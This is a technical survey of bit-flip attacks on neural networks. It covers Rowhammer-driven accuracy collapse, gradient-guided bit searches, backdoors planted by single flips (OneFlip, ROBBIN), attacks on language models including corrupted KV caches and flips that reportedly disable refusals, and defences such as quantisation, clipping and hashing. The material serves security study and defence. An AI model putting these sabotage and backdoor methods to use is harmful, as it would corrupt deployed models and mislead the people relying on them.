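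In *The Weight of a Bit*, Breier and colleagues tested how well image classifiers work after a fault changes bits that nobody chose. They stored the models on a 4-megabyte memory chip, fired one electromagnetic pulse at it and ran the damaged models on a separate GPU. The pulse changed 6% to 7.5% of the bits. Models with floating-point weights lost nearly all their accuracy. In FP32, about 1.3% of the weights became "not a number", a value that makes any sum containing it "not a number" too. But VGG-11 in INT8 was still around 70% accurate, about the same as before the pulse.

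For INT8, 7.5% of 4 megabytes is about 2.5 million wrong bits. The 13-flip attack that Rahaman and colleagues cite cut the accuracy of ResNet-18, whose weights filled 93 million bits, from 69.8% to 0.1%. VGG-11 has about eleven times as many weights, so it can tolerate more errors, but 2.5 million flips is about 190,000 times as many as 13. If 13 bits of ResNet-18 flipped at random, the chance that any of them would be among the 13 the attacker chose is about one in 550,000. Other sets of bits are harmful too, so this isn't the chance of damage.

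*On the Resilience of Deep Learning for Reduced-voltage FPGAs* (2020) also found that networks tolerate undirected faults. Lowering the supply voltage to save energy caused errors, but training largely compensated for them.

Undirected faults can still be unevenly spread. The pulse in Breier and colleagues' experiment overwrote whole rows with the same value and hit the same addresses day after day. In simulations of a data-centre GPU, *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* found errors that affected several bits at once and clustered among neighbouring threads, the parallel strands of a GPU's work. A test that flips single bits uniformly at random is therefore a poor model of both accidents and attacks.

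For a detector, such a test can be badly misleading. Suppose that a detector watches a fraction $c$ of the weights and notices any change there. If $k$ bits flip at random, it raises an alarm with probability

$$1 - (1-c)^k.$$

A detector that checks a tenth of the weights has a 99.5% chance of catching at least one of 50 random flips. An attacker who knows which weights it checks can put all 50 flips elsewhere, which reduces the detection rate to zero. Similarly, a detector that flags only extreme values will catch many random exponent flips but miss an attacker who keeps every weight within its normal range.

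Testing with random flips can also make a detector look worse than it is, because missed flips may count against it even when they do no harm. Rahaman and colleagues tested their detector against random and targeted flips and against attacks that adapt to the defence. A detection rate measured only on random flips is useful to an operator worried about ageing hardware, provided the flips resemble real faults, but it is a poor guide to how well the detector would catch an attacker who chooses the bits.

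## How a few flipped bits destroy a model's accuracy

In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) flipped 100 random bits in an image classifier with 8-bit weights, and its accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Flipping 13 bits that they chose using gradients, which training uses to improve a model, reduced the same classifier to guessing. An attack like this normally requires the model's weights and a way to flip exactly the chosen bits, though later attacks require less.

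### Estimating the harm from one flip

Training sums up a model's errors in one number, the loss. The gradient $g$ of a weight is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. If a flip changes the weight by $\Delta w$, the loss changes by roughly

$$\Delta L \approx g\,\Delta w.$$

If a model stores its weights as 8-bit integers with a scale of 0.01, flipping the top bit of a weight changes it by 1.28.

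| Stored number | Gradient | Bit that flips | Change in the weight | Estimated change in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.5 | Top | +1.28 | +0.64 |
| 3 | 0.5 | Top | −1.28 | −0.64 |
| −3 | 0.001 | Top | +1.28 | +0.001 |
| 2 | 0.5 | Bottom | +0.01 | +0.005 |

Only the first flip does much harm. The second slightly improves the model on the examples used for the estimate, the third is in a weight that hardly matters, and the fourth barely changes the weight.

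Random flips also partly cancel, because some raise the loss and others lower it. If 100 random flips each change the loss by 0.001 in a random direction, the total change is typically about 0.01, since random steps add up with the square root of their number. If an attacker instead chooses 13 flips that each raise the loss by 0.3, the total increase is 3.9.

The estimate is reliable only for small changes, and 1.28 is a large change for a weight of −0.03. The next term in the approximation is $\tfrac{1}{2}h(\Delta w)^2$, where $h$ is the rate at which the gradient changes with the weight. If $h$ is −0.6, this term subtracts 0.49, so the first flip in the table adds only 0.15 to the loss. An attacker can therefore use gradients to shortlist flips but still has to test them.

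### The progressive bit search

Rakin and colleagues combine the shortlist and the trial in a loop:

1. Run a batch of images through the model and compute the gradient of the loss for every stored bit. This is the weight's gradient multiplied by the bit's place value, so it already accounts for how far a flip would move the weight.
2. In each layer, take the bit with the largest gradient, flip it if that should raise the loss, measure the new loss and restore the bit.
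3. Compare the layers and keep the one flip that raised the loss most.
4. Repeat with the damaged model until its accuracy is no better than guessing.

The search needs only 128 or 256 sample images. It doesn't need their correct labels, because it uses the undamaged model's predictions as the reference. ResNet-18, the classifier in the 13-flip result, has about 20 layers. With one trial flip per layer in each round, 13 rounds take about 260 trial flips, compared with 93 million to try every bit once.

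The loop never replaces earlier flips with a better combination, so a smaller set of bits might do the same damage. The published counts are therefore upper limits on how many flips an attacker needs.

The researchers attacked four classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Over five trials, the median number of flips needed to bring accuracy below 0.2% was 17 for AlexNet, 13 for ResNet-18, and 11 each for ResNet-34 and ResNet-50. Random guessing would give 0.1%. The researchers simulated all these flips in software.

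Errors near the input can grow as later layers process them. When Rakin and colleagues restricted the search to the first layer of VGG16, which sorted small photographs into ten classes, 20 flips cut accuracy to 10.06%, while 20 flips in the last layer left it at 84.61%. But in ResNets, whose shortcuts carry values past some layers, the chosen bits were spread more evenly across the layers.

### One bit in a floating-point model

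Rakin and colleagues attacked 8-bit models because floating-point ones were too easy to attack. In *Terminal Brain Damage*, Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) measured how easily flipped bits damage floating-point models, using 19 image classifiers with 32-bit weights. They called a weight vulnerable if flipping one of its bits reduced the model's accuracy by more than a tenth of its original value.

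Researchers flipped every bit of every weight in eight small models that read handwritten digits. Testing the ImageNet version of VGG16 this way would have taken about 942 days, so for the ImageNet models they flipped only the top exponent bit in samples of 20,000 weights. In 18 of the 19 models, between 40% and 51% of the weights were vulnerable. In the other model, 99% were vulnerable because its activation function let large negative values through, whereas the usual function, ReLU, replaces them with zero. Flipping a single bit could destroy over 90% of the accuracy of most of the models, or of all 19 according to the paper's introduction.

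Random flips are therefore dangerous in this format. About 42% of VGG16's weights had one vulnerable bit among their 32, so each random flip has a 1.3% chance of doing serious damage. After about 52 random flips, there is an even chance that at least one has done serious damage.

Hong and colleagues also simulated a Rowhammer attacker who knew nothing about the model and couldn't choose where the flips landed. They took the weak memory cells from a database of 12 memory setups and ran 25 trials on each. On average, 15.6 of the 25 trials damaged VGG16, with a range of 24 on the weakest memory to 1 on a much stronger setup. Only six of the 300 trials crashed the program. The simulation favored the attacker by confining the flips to the memory of the program running the model.

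The researchers had started on a physical machine but stopped using it because results from their own memory chips would have been hard to generalise. Lin and colleagues later ruined a floating-point classifier's accuracy by physically flipping a single bit in GPU memory.

### DeepHammer and real memory

In *DeepHammer*, Yao, Rakin and Fan (2020) adapted the search for which bits to flip to real hardware. They first tested a DDR3 memory module, an older type used with ordinary processors, and found about 600,000 bits that Rowhammer could flip. Their search then skipped any weight bit that could not be placed in a suitable one of these vulnerable cells and tried the next best bit.

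The attack on the real machine targeted an 8-bit VGG-16 that sorted small photographs into ten classes with 93.24% accuracy. Three different sets of 13, 18 and 20 bit flips each reduced accuracy to below 11%, after 66 to 96 seconds of hammering. Finding the weak cells beforehand took about five hours for each of the memory module's 16 banks.

The paper's results for its other models, including three of the classifiers from the 2019 search, show what would happen if all the selected bits flipped.

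| ImageNet model, 8-bit weights | Flips needed if any bit can flip (2019, median) | Flips needed with DeepHammer's search (2020, minimum) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 13 | 24 |
| ResNet-34 | 11 | 23 |
| ResNet-50 | 11 | 23 |

A test on the smaller ResNet-20 suggests that the limits of real memory don't explain the whole increase. The model needed 21 flips with those limits and 20 without them. The number of flips also varies a lot between model designs, and MobileNet-V2 needed only two.

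The search can fail if the memory module has very few weak cells. When Yao and colleagues repeated it in simulation with a thousandth of the module's weak cells, the attack still ruined the accuracy of AlexNet and VGG-11 but didn't reach its goal on VGG-16 or ResNet-20. Additional flips outside the chosen set also made the attack less effective.

The damaged models assigned nearly all images to a single class instead of answering at random. With ten equally common classes, this gives about 10% accuracy. The researchers could choose the class by using images from one class to search for bits to flip. In one such search, 18 flips put 99.63% of the test images in the chosen class.

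### Three flips in a language model

Language models have far more weights than these classifiers, but destroying their accuracy doesn't take more flips. *BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025) reports that three flips by a software-based attack called GenBFA cut the accuracy of an 8-bit Llama 3 8B Instruct on MMLU from 67.3% to 0%. MMLU is a collection of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects.

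Guessing among four answers would score about 25%, so a score of zero suggests that the model no longer gave recognisable answers. This fits with *SilentStriker* (2025), which states that GenBFA makes models produce gibberish and is therefore easy to detect.

*SBFA* (2025) reports the same collapse to 0% from one flip, where GenBFA needed three or four. *TFL* lists Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 among the affected model families. Since one flip can move an 8-bit weight by at most 128 steps, the flip in 8-bit models may have hit one of the numbers they store in more precise formats. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) notes that SBFA's search includes floating-point biases (constants added to a layer's sums) and normalisation weights (which rescale values inside the model). The paper does not include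 GenBFA or SBFA among the attacks on real systems it discusses.

Abumandour and colleagues simulated up to 64 random bit flips in each of four 8-bit language models. The flips reduced the models to guessing in up to 12.5% of runs, so *Invisible Hands* (2025) goes a little too far in stating that corrupting random bits doesn't disrupt language models.

Flips in the scale factors that 8-bit weights share are a possible cause of those failures. Flips in the more precise weights can't explain most of them, because these weights hold less than 0.04% of the bits, so 64 random flips would hit them in under 3% of runs.

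### Does the attacker need the weights and the right bits?

Most of these attacks assume that the attacker knows the weights and can flip whichever bits the search selects. Few attackers will have both abilities, so the small number of flips needed, whether 13 or three, is a poor measure of everyday risk.

The first assumption is often realistic because many companies deploy models whose weights are public, as Yao and colleagues point out. Retraining part of such a model doesn't make it safe. Hong and colleagues kept the first ten layers of two public classifiers and trained the rest to recognise traffic signs or flowers. Every vulnerable weight they found in the unchanged layers was still vulnerable in the new models. *Invisible Hands* needs neither gradients nor the victim's data, but it still selects bits using a public model of the same architecture, according to Abumandour and colleagues.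 A company that trained its own model and kept the weights secret is much better protected against attacks that depend on choosing specific bits.

Getting the right bits to flip depends on the memory. Abumandour and colleagues calculate the chances of an attacker who has tested $m$ pages of memory and needs $r$ particular bits, each in a different page of the model. If each cell is weak with probability $p$ and the attacker divides the pages equally among the bits, the chance of placing all of them is

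$$\left(1-(1-p)^{m/r}\right)^r.$$

If one gibibyte of memory is tested and one cell per 100 million is weak, the chance is 0.26% for one bit and about $2 \times 10^{-113}$ for 28 bits.

The formula underestimates the attacker's chance of success because it divides the pages equally among the target bits, while an attacker could search all the pages for each bit. On the median module in an earlier study of 40 DDR4 modules, 33 bits per million could flip. Each target bit would then have about nine suitable pages, and an attacker would find pages for all 28 bits over 99% of the time. The formula gives a chance of less than one in $10^{16}$. On the strongest module in that study, where only 0.11 bits per million could flip, even searching all the pages for each bit would almost certainly fail.

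Bit-flip rates in GPU memory have moved from the low end of this range towards the high end. On the RTX A6000, GPUHammer produced 16 flips per gigabyte, or about 0.002 per million bits, while GPUThor produced 114,488 per gigabyte, or about 13 per million bits.

### An attack that accepts almost any flip

Abumandour and colleagues avoid both assumptions with an attack called CoarseHammer. It targets the small groups of more precise numbers, where it can use a flip anywhere, instead of searching the 8-bit weights for the best bits. It needs the model's architecture but not its weights, gradients or test data.

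In an 8-bit image classifier, the targets are mostly biases stored as 32-bit integers. Flipping bit $k$ of a bias with scale $s$ changes it by $s \times 2^k$. If $s$ is 0.0001, flipping any of the top 18 bits changes the bias by more than 1.28, the largest possible change to an 8-bit weight with a scale of 0.01. The model adds the wrong bias to every output of the affected channel, whatever the input. In ResNet18, one random flip among these higher-precision numbers lowered accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, compared with a median of zero for a flip among the 8-bit weights.

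The researchers first simulated the attack on six image and speech classifiers and four language models, assuming that every flip hit a targeted bit. On each model, at least 81.5% of runs reduced accuracy to no better than always giving the most common answer, and the median successful run needed at most 24 flips.

They then simulated realistic memory for the six classifiers. With one weak cell per 100 million, CoarseHammer succeeded in up to 84% of runs, while DeepHammer and two other attacks that search for particular bits never succeeded. This comparison favours CoarseHammer because all the simulated memory was stronger than the median DDR4 module. When the researchers counted any relative loss of more than 10% as a success, DeepHammer did better in four of 24 comparisons.

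The last experiment used real bit flips on an Intel desktop whose memory had a built-in Rowhammer defence. The attacker prepared 16 weak pages and arranged for parts of the model to be stored in them.

| Model | Accuracy before | Median accuracy after | Accuracy from always giving the most common answer | Average number of flips on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet8 | 78.0% | 10.5% | 11.2% | 2.7 |
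| ResNet18 | 95.9% | 9.3% | 11.2% | 11.7 |
| ResNet50 | 96.1% | 21.6% | 11.2% | 9.7 |
| MobileNetV1 | 85.4% | 52.8% | 50.0% | 3.9 |
| DS-CNN | 92.0% | 9.9% | 9.6% | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.4% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 66.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 56.5% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 64.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 62.2% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 66.3 |
| Phi-4-Mini | 63.3% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 67.0 |

Fewer than 3% of the attacks on the classifiers crashed the program, and none of those on the language models did. The results are the best evidence so far that keeping an 8-bit model's weights secret doesn't protect it from sabotage. They also weaken the advice to retrain often. In a simulation in which the owner kept training the model during the attack, the attack reduced four of the six classifiers to random guessing in every run, ResNet18 in 92% of runs, and ResNet50 in 44%.

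The attacker must run a program on the same processor as the model and already know the model's architecture, which earlier researchers have recovered by observing a model from outside. The memory must also have weak cells in usable places. The experiment ran on a CPU, and its largest model had 3.8 billion parameters, so it doesn't show that the attack works on a large model in a data-centre GPU. The method also couldn't reach an accelerator that keeps the precise numbers in its own on-chip memory. Because CoarseHammer uses whatever flips it gets, it can ruin a model's accuracy but can't, for example, plant a backdoor.

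### Designs that limit the damage

One way to reduce the harm from a wrong weight is to limit the model's activations, the values that each layer passes on. Hong and colleagues tried this on floating-point models and measured how many weights remained vulnerable to a single simulated bit flip.

| Model | Upper limit on activations | Accuracy without a flip | Vulnerable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
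| Small digit reader | None | 98.1% | 50.2% |
| Small digit reader | 6, present during training | 98.2% | 1.4% |
| AlexNet | None | 56.5% | 47.3% |
| AlexNet | 6, added after training | 39.8% | 2.8% |
| AlexNet | Largest normal value in each layer | 56.5% | 5.3% |
| VGG16 | None | 64.3% | 41.1% |
| VGG16 | 6, added after training | 38.6% | 11.7% |
| VGG16 | Largest normal value in each layer | 64.3% | 12.1% |

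Setting the limit separately for each layer is the better choice for a finished model because it gives most of the protection without losing accuracy. It works well against random flips, but an attacker who knows about the limit can pick a weight that is still vulnerable. In VGG16, 12.1% of the 138 million weights, or about 17 million, remain vulnerable.

Such limits do little against CoarseHammer. A flipped bias can hold a channel at its upper limit for every input, so the value is wrong but within range. In simulation, Abumandour and colleagues added a limit to each activation layer, and the attack's success rate didn't change on any of the six classifiers. The 8-bit format already imposed nearly the same limits. Stricter limits, set separately for each channel, lowered the success rate on ResNet50 from 89.8% to 66.5%, but it stayed between 96.8% and 100% on the other five models.

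Weight clipping limits the size of the weights, usually during training. Like regularisation, it helps mainly in 8-bit models. For example, clipping the largest weight from 1.27 to 0.32 reduces the largest change a single bit flip can make from 1.28 to about 0.32, and leaves most of the smaller weights unchanged. However, the model can no longer use large weights, even where they help. An attacker who knows about the clipping can compensate by flipping more bits or target the biases.

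Smaller weights do little to protect floating-point models from bit flips. Hong and colleagues tested dropout and batch normalisation, two training techniques that made the weights smaller, and found that the share of vulnerable weights fell by at most 6.3 percentage points. They didn't test clipping, which also makes weights smaller.

Coarser number formats help more. When Hong and colleagues converted all the parameters of a digit reader to 8 bits, the share of parameters vulnerable to a single flip fell from 49% to zero, and accuracy fell only from 99.24% to 99.03%. The larger ImageNet classifiers that Rakin and colleagues converted to 8 bits without retraining lost less than half a percentage point of accuracy. Converting every parameter matters because many 8-bit models keep 32-bit biases, which CoarseHammer exploits.

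Storing weights in fewer than 8 bits brings no clear benefit against an attacker who can choose several bits to flip. In the 2019 search, the median number of flips needed for ResNet-20 fell from 10 with 8-bit weights to 7 with 4-bit weights, while for ResNet-56 it rose from 18 to 21. CoarseHammer also succeeded in at least 94.6% of simulated runs on models with 4-bit or 6-bit weights.

One-bit weights make the progressive bit search much harder. Abumandour and colleagues cite a study in which one-bit weights raised the average number of flips needed for ResNet-20 from 28 to 541. Hong's digit reader had one-bit values for nearly all its weights. Its accuracy fell by 0.85 percentage points, and 1% of its parameters were still vulnerable to a single flip. One-bit weights also leave the biases exposed, because storing biases in one bit would reduce accuracy too much.

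Making a network larger somewhat increases the number of flips needed to destroy its accuracy. Yao and colleagues doubled the width of ResNet-20, which roughly quadruples the number of weights, and its accuracy was still 14.19% after 30 flips, while the original's had fallen to 10.92% after 21.

Protecting only the most dangerous bits has limited effect. Yao and colleagues ran their search on VGG-16, marked the bits it found as impossible to flip, and searched again. After ten rounds, the search was still finding new bits that did about as much damage. Similarly, when Rakin and colleagues trained a model to tolerate flipped bits, the attack found others among the 93 million.

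## Changes that leave accuracy intact

A collapse in accuracy is easy to notice when someone tests the model. A backdoor is harder to find because the attacker aims for a high attack success rate on inputs that contain the trigger and unchanged accuracy on all other inputs. BadEngram pursued both aims by editing a model file, and other researchers have done so since 2019 by flipping bits in a model already loaded into memory. Hommes and colleagues used a hardware fault to trigger a backdoor they had planted beforehand, whereas in the attacks below, the fault plants the backdoor and a pattern in the input triggers it.

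### Why an ordinary test set shows nothing

In a hypothetical traffic-sign classifier, the final layer gives each class a score and picks the highest. One neuron in the preceding layer outputs about 0.1 for ordinary pictures. It feeds the "stop" score through a weight of 0.7 and the "90 km/h" score through a weight of 0.75. For one picture of a stop sign, the other neurons together contribute 6 to "stop" and 3 to "90 km/h". An attacker flips one bit, which doubles the 0.75 weight to 1.5. The attacker has also found a pattern that raises the neuron's output to 10 when added to a picture.

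| Picture of a stop sign | Neuron's output | Weight to "90 km/h" | "Stop" score | "90 km/h" score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, before the flip | 0.1 | 0.75 | 6.07 | 3.08 | Stop |
| Ordinary, after the flip | 0.1 | 1.5 | 6.07 | 3.15 | Stop |
| With the trigger, before the flip | 10 | 0.75 | 13 | 10.5 | Stop |
| With the trigger, after the flip | 10 | 1.5 | 13 | 18 | 90 km/h |

The change in the weight and the neuron's two outputs come from an illustration in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025). The other numbers are invented.

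Only the last row gives a wrong answer, and an ordinary test set contains no pictures of that kind. On an ordinary picture, the flip adds less than 0.08 to one score, which can change the answer only if two classes were almost tied. Testing more ordinary pictures doesn't help detect the flip. Even if a share $f$ of the test inputs contains the trigger, misreading them can lower the measured accuracy by at most $f$, which is 0.001 percentage points for one triggered picture in 100,000.

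An owner who knew the trigger could test for it directly, but trying patterns at random is hopeless because a square of 10 by 10 colour pixels allows about $10^{722}$ of them.

### From 84 flips to one

The first attack of this kind was the Targeted Bit Trojan, introduced in *TBT* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019). The attacker uses gradients to find the neurons that most influence a chosen class, then designs a trigger that makes those neurons output large values. Next, the attacker adjusts a few weights in the final layer until the model assigns triggered images to the chosen class but still classifies ordinary images correctly. To carry out the attack, the attacker flips the bits that differ between the old and new weights.

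On an 8-bit ResNet-18 that sorts small photographs into ten classes, flipping 84 of 88 million bits gave an attack success rate of 92%, but accuracy, which the attack was meant to preserve, fell from 91.9% to 82.28%. With 413 flips, accuracy was 89.09% and the success rate 93.23%. Increasing the number of flips to 803 barely improved accuracy further. The results also depended heavily on the task. On photographs of house numbers, the attack cut a VGG-16's accuracy from 99.56% to 73.87%, a drop that any test would reveal.

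A successor called ProFlip could flip bits in every layer, according to *Aegis* (2023), and needed only 12 flips on a smaller network. Neither attack accounted for which bits can flip in a real memory chip.

Li and colleagues reduced the number of bit flips to one with an attack called OneFlip. Reversing the usual order, they choose the flip first and then design a trigger to suit it. OneFlip targets 32-bit floating-point weights in the final layer. Flipping a weight's top exponent bit would ruin the model, so the attack looks for weights that would move to between 1 and 2 if a lower exponent bit were flipped. Most weights lie between −1 and 1, so the new value is large enough for the trigger to exploit but too small to disturb most ordinary answers. Suitable weights are common. In one ten-class model, the final layer had 789 among its 5,120 weights, with at least 69 for every class.

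| Images and model | Accuracy before | Accuracy lost (points) | Success with flip and trigger | Success with trigger only | Success with flip only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 87.45% | 0.01 | 99.96% | 14.26% | 10.24% |
| Traffic signs, VGG-16 | 90.85% | 0.16 | 99.35% | 4.57% | 3.27% |
| CIFAR-100, PreAct-ResNet-18 | 74.96% | 0.05 | 99.93% | 1.36% | 1.27% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B-16 | 81.07% | 0.003 | 99.33% | 0.65% | 0.11% |

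CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so a loss of 0.01 percentage points is a single image. A tenth of those images already belong to the target class, so the flip alone causes almost no errors. The attack keeps only combinations of weight and trigger that worked on all 1,024 of the attacker's sample images, which makes its success rates a little less surprising.

Retraining gives only partial protection. Li and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 model for five more rounds and let the attacker try other exponent bits in the same weights. The attack's average success rate dropped to about 13%, but the best combination of bits still reached 99.9%. An attacker who can't see the retrained weights would have to find that combination by trial and error on the live model, which is slower and easier to notice.

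*Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (Li et al., 2025) reports a similar result for quantised models. Its attack, SOLEFLIP, had an average success rate of 98.9% and caused no average loss of accuracy.

The OneFlip researchers consider the practical risk low because the attacker must have the model's weights and run a program on the same machine. In *Tossing in the Dark*, Wang, Tang and colleagues study attackers who know only part of the model, which would relax the first condition.

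### What real memory does to the design

Hammering a memory row flips whichever weak cells it contains, including any the attacker did not want to flip. Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *ROBBIN* that earlier backdoors do not account for these unplanned flips and therefore work much less well on hardware than in theory.

OneFlip was re-run on three DDR4 memory modules from different makers, using an ordinary desktop computer and models that classify CIFAR-10 images. Module A had the fewest weak cells and module C the most. OneFlip worked well for ResNet-20 on module A but poorly for the other combinations of model and module.

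| Model and memory | Accuracy before | Accuracy after OneFlip | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, module B | 90.21% | 77.7% | 83.2% |
| ResNet-20, module C | 90.21% | 64.2% | 66.7% |
| VGG-16, module A | 93.34% | 75.2% | 77.3% |
| VGG-16, module B | 93.34% | 52.5% | 85.6% |
| VGG-16, module C | 93.34% | 66.7% | 70.1% |

OneFlip's average accuracy loss of 0.06 points is therefore the loss when exactly one bit changes. In the re-runs above, accuracy fell by 12 to 41 points, so the backdoor was no longer hidden.

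The re-runs may somewhat understate OneFlip's performance. Roy and colleagues gave every attack a trigger of the same size in the same place, whereas OneFlip normally designs a faint pattern for the whole image. The different trigger could explain part of the lower success rates, but not the lost accuracy, since ordinary images contain no trigger. Roy and colleagues also applied one map of weak cells, made with sustained hammering, to every attack. A OneFlip attacker has hundreds of weights to choose from and might find one with no other weak cells nearby. Li and colleagues reproduced the physical technique on DDR3 and DDR4 memory, but they don't report how many unplanned flips it caused.

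The Don't Knock attack had the same difficulty, although it plans only one flip per page (a 4-kilobyte block) to allow for the limits of real memory. Roy and colleagues hammered 112 pages of an 8-bit VGG-16 on module B for this attack and counted 3,409 flips, or about 30 per page. The attack's success rate was around 63%.

ROBBIN starts from the flips that the chip actually produces, which the attacker finds by mapping its weak cells. For each page of the model, the attack uses gradients to estimate which weak memory pages would help the backdoor most. It tests each of the 20 best candidates by applying all of its flips to a copy of the model and measuring accuracy and attack success. It keeps the placement that raises the success rate most without pushing accuracy below a set limit, then moves on to the next page. Unplanned flips are no longer a problem, because the tests include every flip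 in the chosen memory page.

| Model, CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after ROBBIN | Loss (points) | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, 32-bit | 90.21% | About 85% | About 5 | About 90% |
| ResNet-20, 8-bit | 90.73% | 85.4% on average | 5.3 | About 90% |
| VGG-16, 32-bit | 93.34% | Above 85% | Up to 8 | Above 90% |
| VGG-16, 8-bit | 93.56% | 91.4% on average | 2.2 | Above 90% |
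| ResNet-50, 8-bit | 90.9% | 87.3% | 3.6 | 84.4% |

The paper reports close to 90% attack success with accuracy above 83% on all three modules. The attack is far more reliable than the earlier ones, but it still lowers accuracy. A fall from 90% to 85% means 50% more mistakes. On 500 labelled images, chance typically shifts measured accuracy by about 1.3 points, so a five-point drop would usually be detectable.

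The owner would have to test the copy in memory, though, because a freshly loaded one would be clean.

Even without the flips, the trigger misled the 32-bit ResNet-20 on 49% of inputs and the 8-bit version on 62%. The flips on module B raised these rates to 90% and 95%. An attacker who needed to fool the model only half the time could use the same patch as an adversarial input without altering memory. OneFlip's triggers, by contrast, had almost no effect without the flip.

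Roy and colleagues report 97.7% attack success for ROBBIN on an 8-bit ResNet-50 using ImageNet, with accuracy falling from 88.8% to 84.9%. The starting accuracy is well above the 80.26% that Lin and colleagues measured for the same type of network, so the two papers may have counted correct answers differently.

Like OneFlip, ROBBIN requires the model's weights and a program on the victim's machine. A defender who has made the same map of weak cells can keep the model off the weak pages. In a test on module B, this restored ResNet-20's accuracy to 91% and left only the trigger's own effect. But 7.1% of the pages on module A were weak, 36.7% on module B and 60.9% on module C. Avoiding all of them would leave little of module A's memory unused, but most of module C's.

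### Fluent text, wrong answers

The SilentStriker attack flips bits so that a language model's text stays fluent but its answers become wrong, whereas GenBFA reduces the model's output to gibberish. Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *SANAI*, report that SilentStriker cut Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MMLU score from 70.0% to 37.0%. That is still above the 25% expected from guessing, which fits a model whose answers are readable but often wrong.

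SilentStriker has no trigger and harms every user, so it is not a backdoor. A test with known answers would easily detect it, but a check for only garbled or repetitive text would not. The score dropped by 33 points, whereas chance typically moves the score on 200 questions by about three.

Bit flips can also stop a model from refusing harmful requests, according to published work described in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (Yamamoto and Matsuura, 2026).

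### A corrupted cache behind correct weights

Yamamoto and Matsuura studied a target outside the weights, the KV cache. As a language model processes a prompt, each attention layer computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value, and the server keeps them in this cache in GPU memory to avoid recomputing them. Many requests to one service begin with the same instructions. vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, computes the keys and values for that shared beginning once and reuses that copy for every matching request, in blocks of typically 16 tokens.

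For each new token, an attention layer combines the stored values $v_i$ into

$$o = \sum_i a_i v_i,$$

where the factors $a_i$ express how relevant each earlier token is and add up to one. If a bit flip changes a number in $v_3$ by $\Delta$, the corresponding number in $o$ changes by $a_3\Delta$, and the later layers carry the error on into the text. The weights still match their checksum, because the flip hit something the model had calculated from them. ML10's definition doesn't cover this attack either, since a cached value is not a parameter.

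In 2,400 trials on the language model Qwen3-8B, researchers used software to flip single bits in cached values stored in the 16-bit format BF16. No answer changed in 325 trials. In 176, the text became incoherent or repetitive, and 127 of these involved the top exponent bit. In the remaining 1,899, some or all of the answers changed. For 13 of the 16 bit positions, fewer than 1% of trials ended in incoherent text, so a filter for garbled output would almost never detect a flip in those positions.

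A changed answer may still be correct. The study compared each answer with the one the model gave before the flip, but did not check whether either was correct. In one example, the flip changed the suggested label in a request for a picture of an atom from "Helium" to "Oxygen", which does no harm. The model always picked its most likely next token, so any difference had to come from the flip. Many services pick tokens partly at random, so their answers vary between requests even without a flip. A flip in the lowest fraction bit, which changed about a fifth of the answers, may do no more damage than that variation. The evidence for harm is much stronger for the upper exponent bits, where the damage is also easier to see.

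The damage spreads because requests share the block. If each request has a probability $c$ of getting a changed answer, about $cN$ of the next $N$ answers will change. Yamamoto and Matsuura sent 100 further requests after each of 240 flips, on two models, and found no sign of the effect fading. For a flipped sign bit on Qwen3-8B, $c$ was about 0.5. If that rate continued, a service receiving 10,000 requests a day that begin with the same instructions would return about 5,000 changed answers a day until the server discarded the block. Requests that began with different instructions were unaffected in all 120 trials that tested this.

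The weight altered in OneFlip has almost no effect unless the trigger is present. This is a counterexample to Yamamoto and Matsuura's argument that corrupted weights lack such selectiveness and affect every request uniformly.

The proposed remedy is to hash the cached blocks. When a block is complete, the server stores a SHA-256 hash of its keys and values with the block's records. Before each request reuses the block, the server hashes it again. If the two hashes differ, it discards the block and recomputes it from the weights. In a test, the check caught all 120 flips and raised no false alarms in 3,000 requests without a flip. It can't undo answers the server has already given, but it limits further damage to one batch of requests.

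A bit flip would still go undetected if it happened before the server computed the first hash, or after a check but before the GPU read the block.

The check's effect on speed is less certain than its ability to detect changes. The model produced 13.80 tokens per second with the check and 13.69 without it, a difference that is just noise. But the test handled one request at a time on a machine whose CPU and GPU share memory. On an ordinary server, the check would first have to copy the data from the GPU to the CPU. Each block of Qwen3-8B's cache is 2.25 mebibytes, so a shared prefix of 10,000 tokens fills about 1.5 gigabytes. At the speeds implied by Spoczynski and Melara's estimate for hashing model files, checking that prefix would take half a second to a second per request. Hashing on the GPU would avoid the transfer and shorten the time between the check and the read.

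Nobody has yet shown that Rowhammer can hit a chosen block of a shared cache. An earlier attack, CacheTrap, targeted the cache of a single request, which exists only briefly. ECC would correct the single bit flips in these experiments if the operator had enabled it. Yamamoto and Matsuura sent vLLM's maintainers a report and a proposed patch in April 2026, but the maintainers declined the patch because they didn't consider the attack plausible in current deployments.

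## Checking stored weights with checksums, authentication codes and error-correcting codes

Yamamoto and Matsuura detected flipped bits in a cache by hashing each block when it was complete and again before each use. Weights are easier to check this way because they stay the same while the model serves users, so the operator can compute the reference values once, before deployment. Any later mismatch means a bit has changed, even if the model still passes every accuracy test, so the method also works against backdoors. The main obstacle is that a GPU reads the weights about once per token, and checking them thoroughly on every read takes time, memory or new circuits.

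### A sum and its blind spot

The check with the lowest overhead adds up a group of weights and stores the total. Flipping the top bit of an INT8 weight subtracts 128 if the weight was zero or positive and adds 128 if it was negative.

| What happens | Weights | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3, −5, 12, 7 | 17 |
| The top bit of 3 flips | −125, −5, 12, 7 | −111 |
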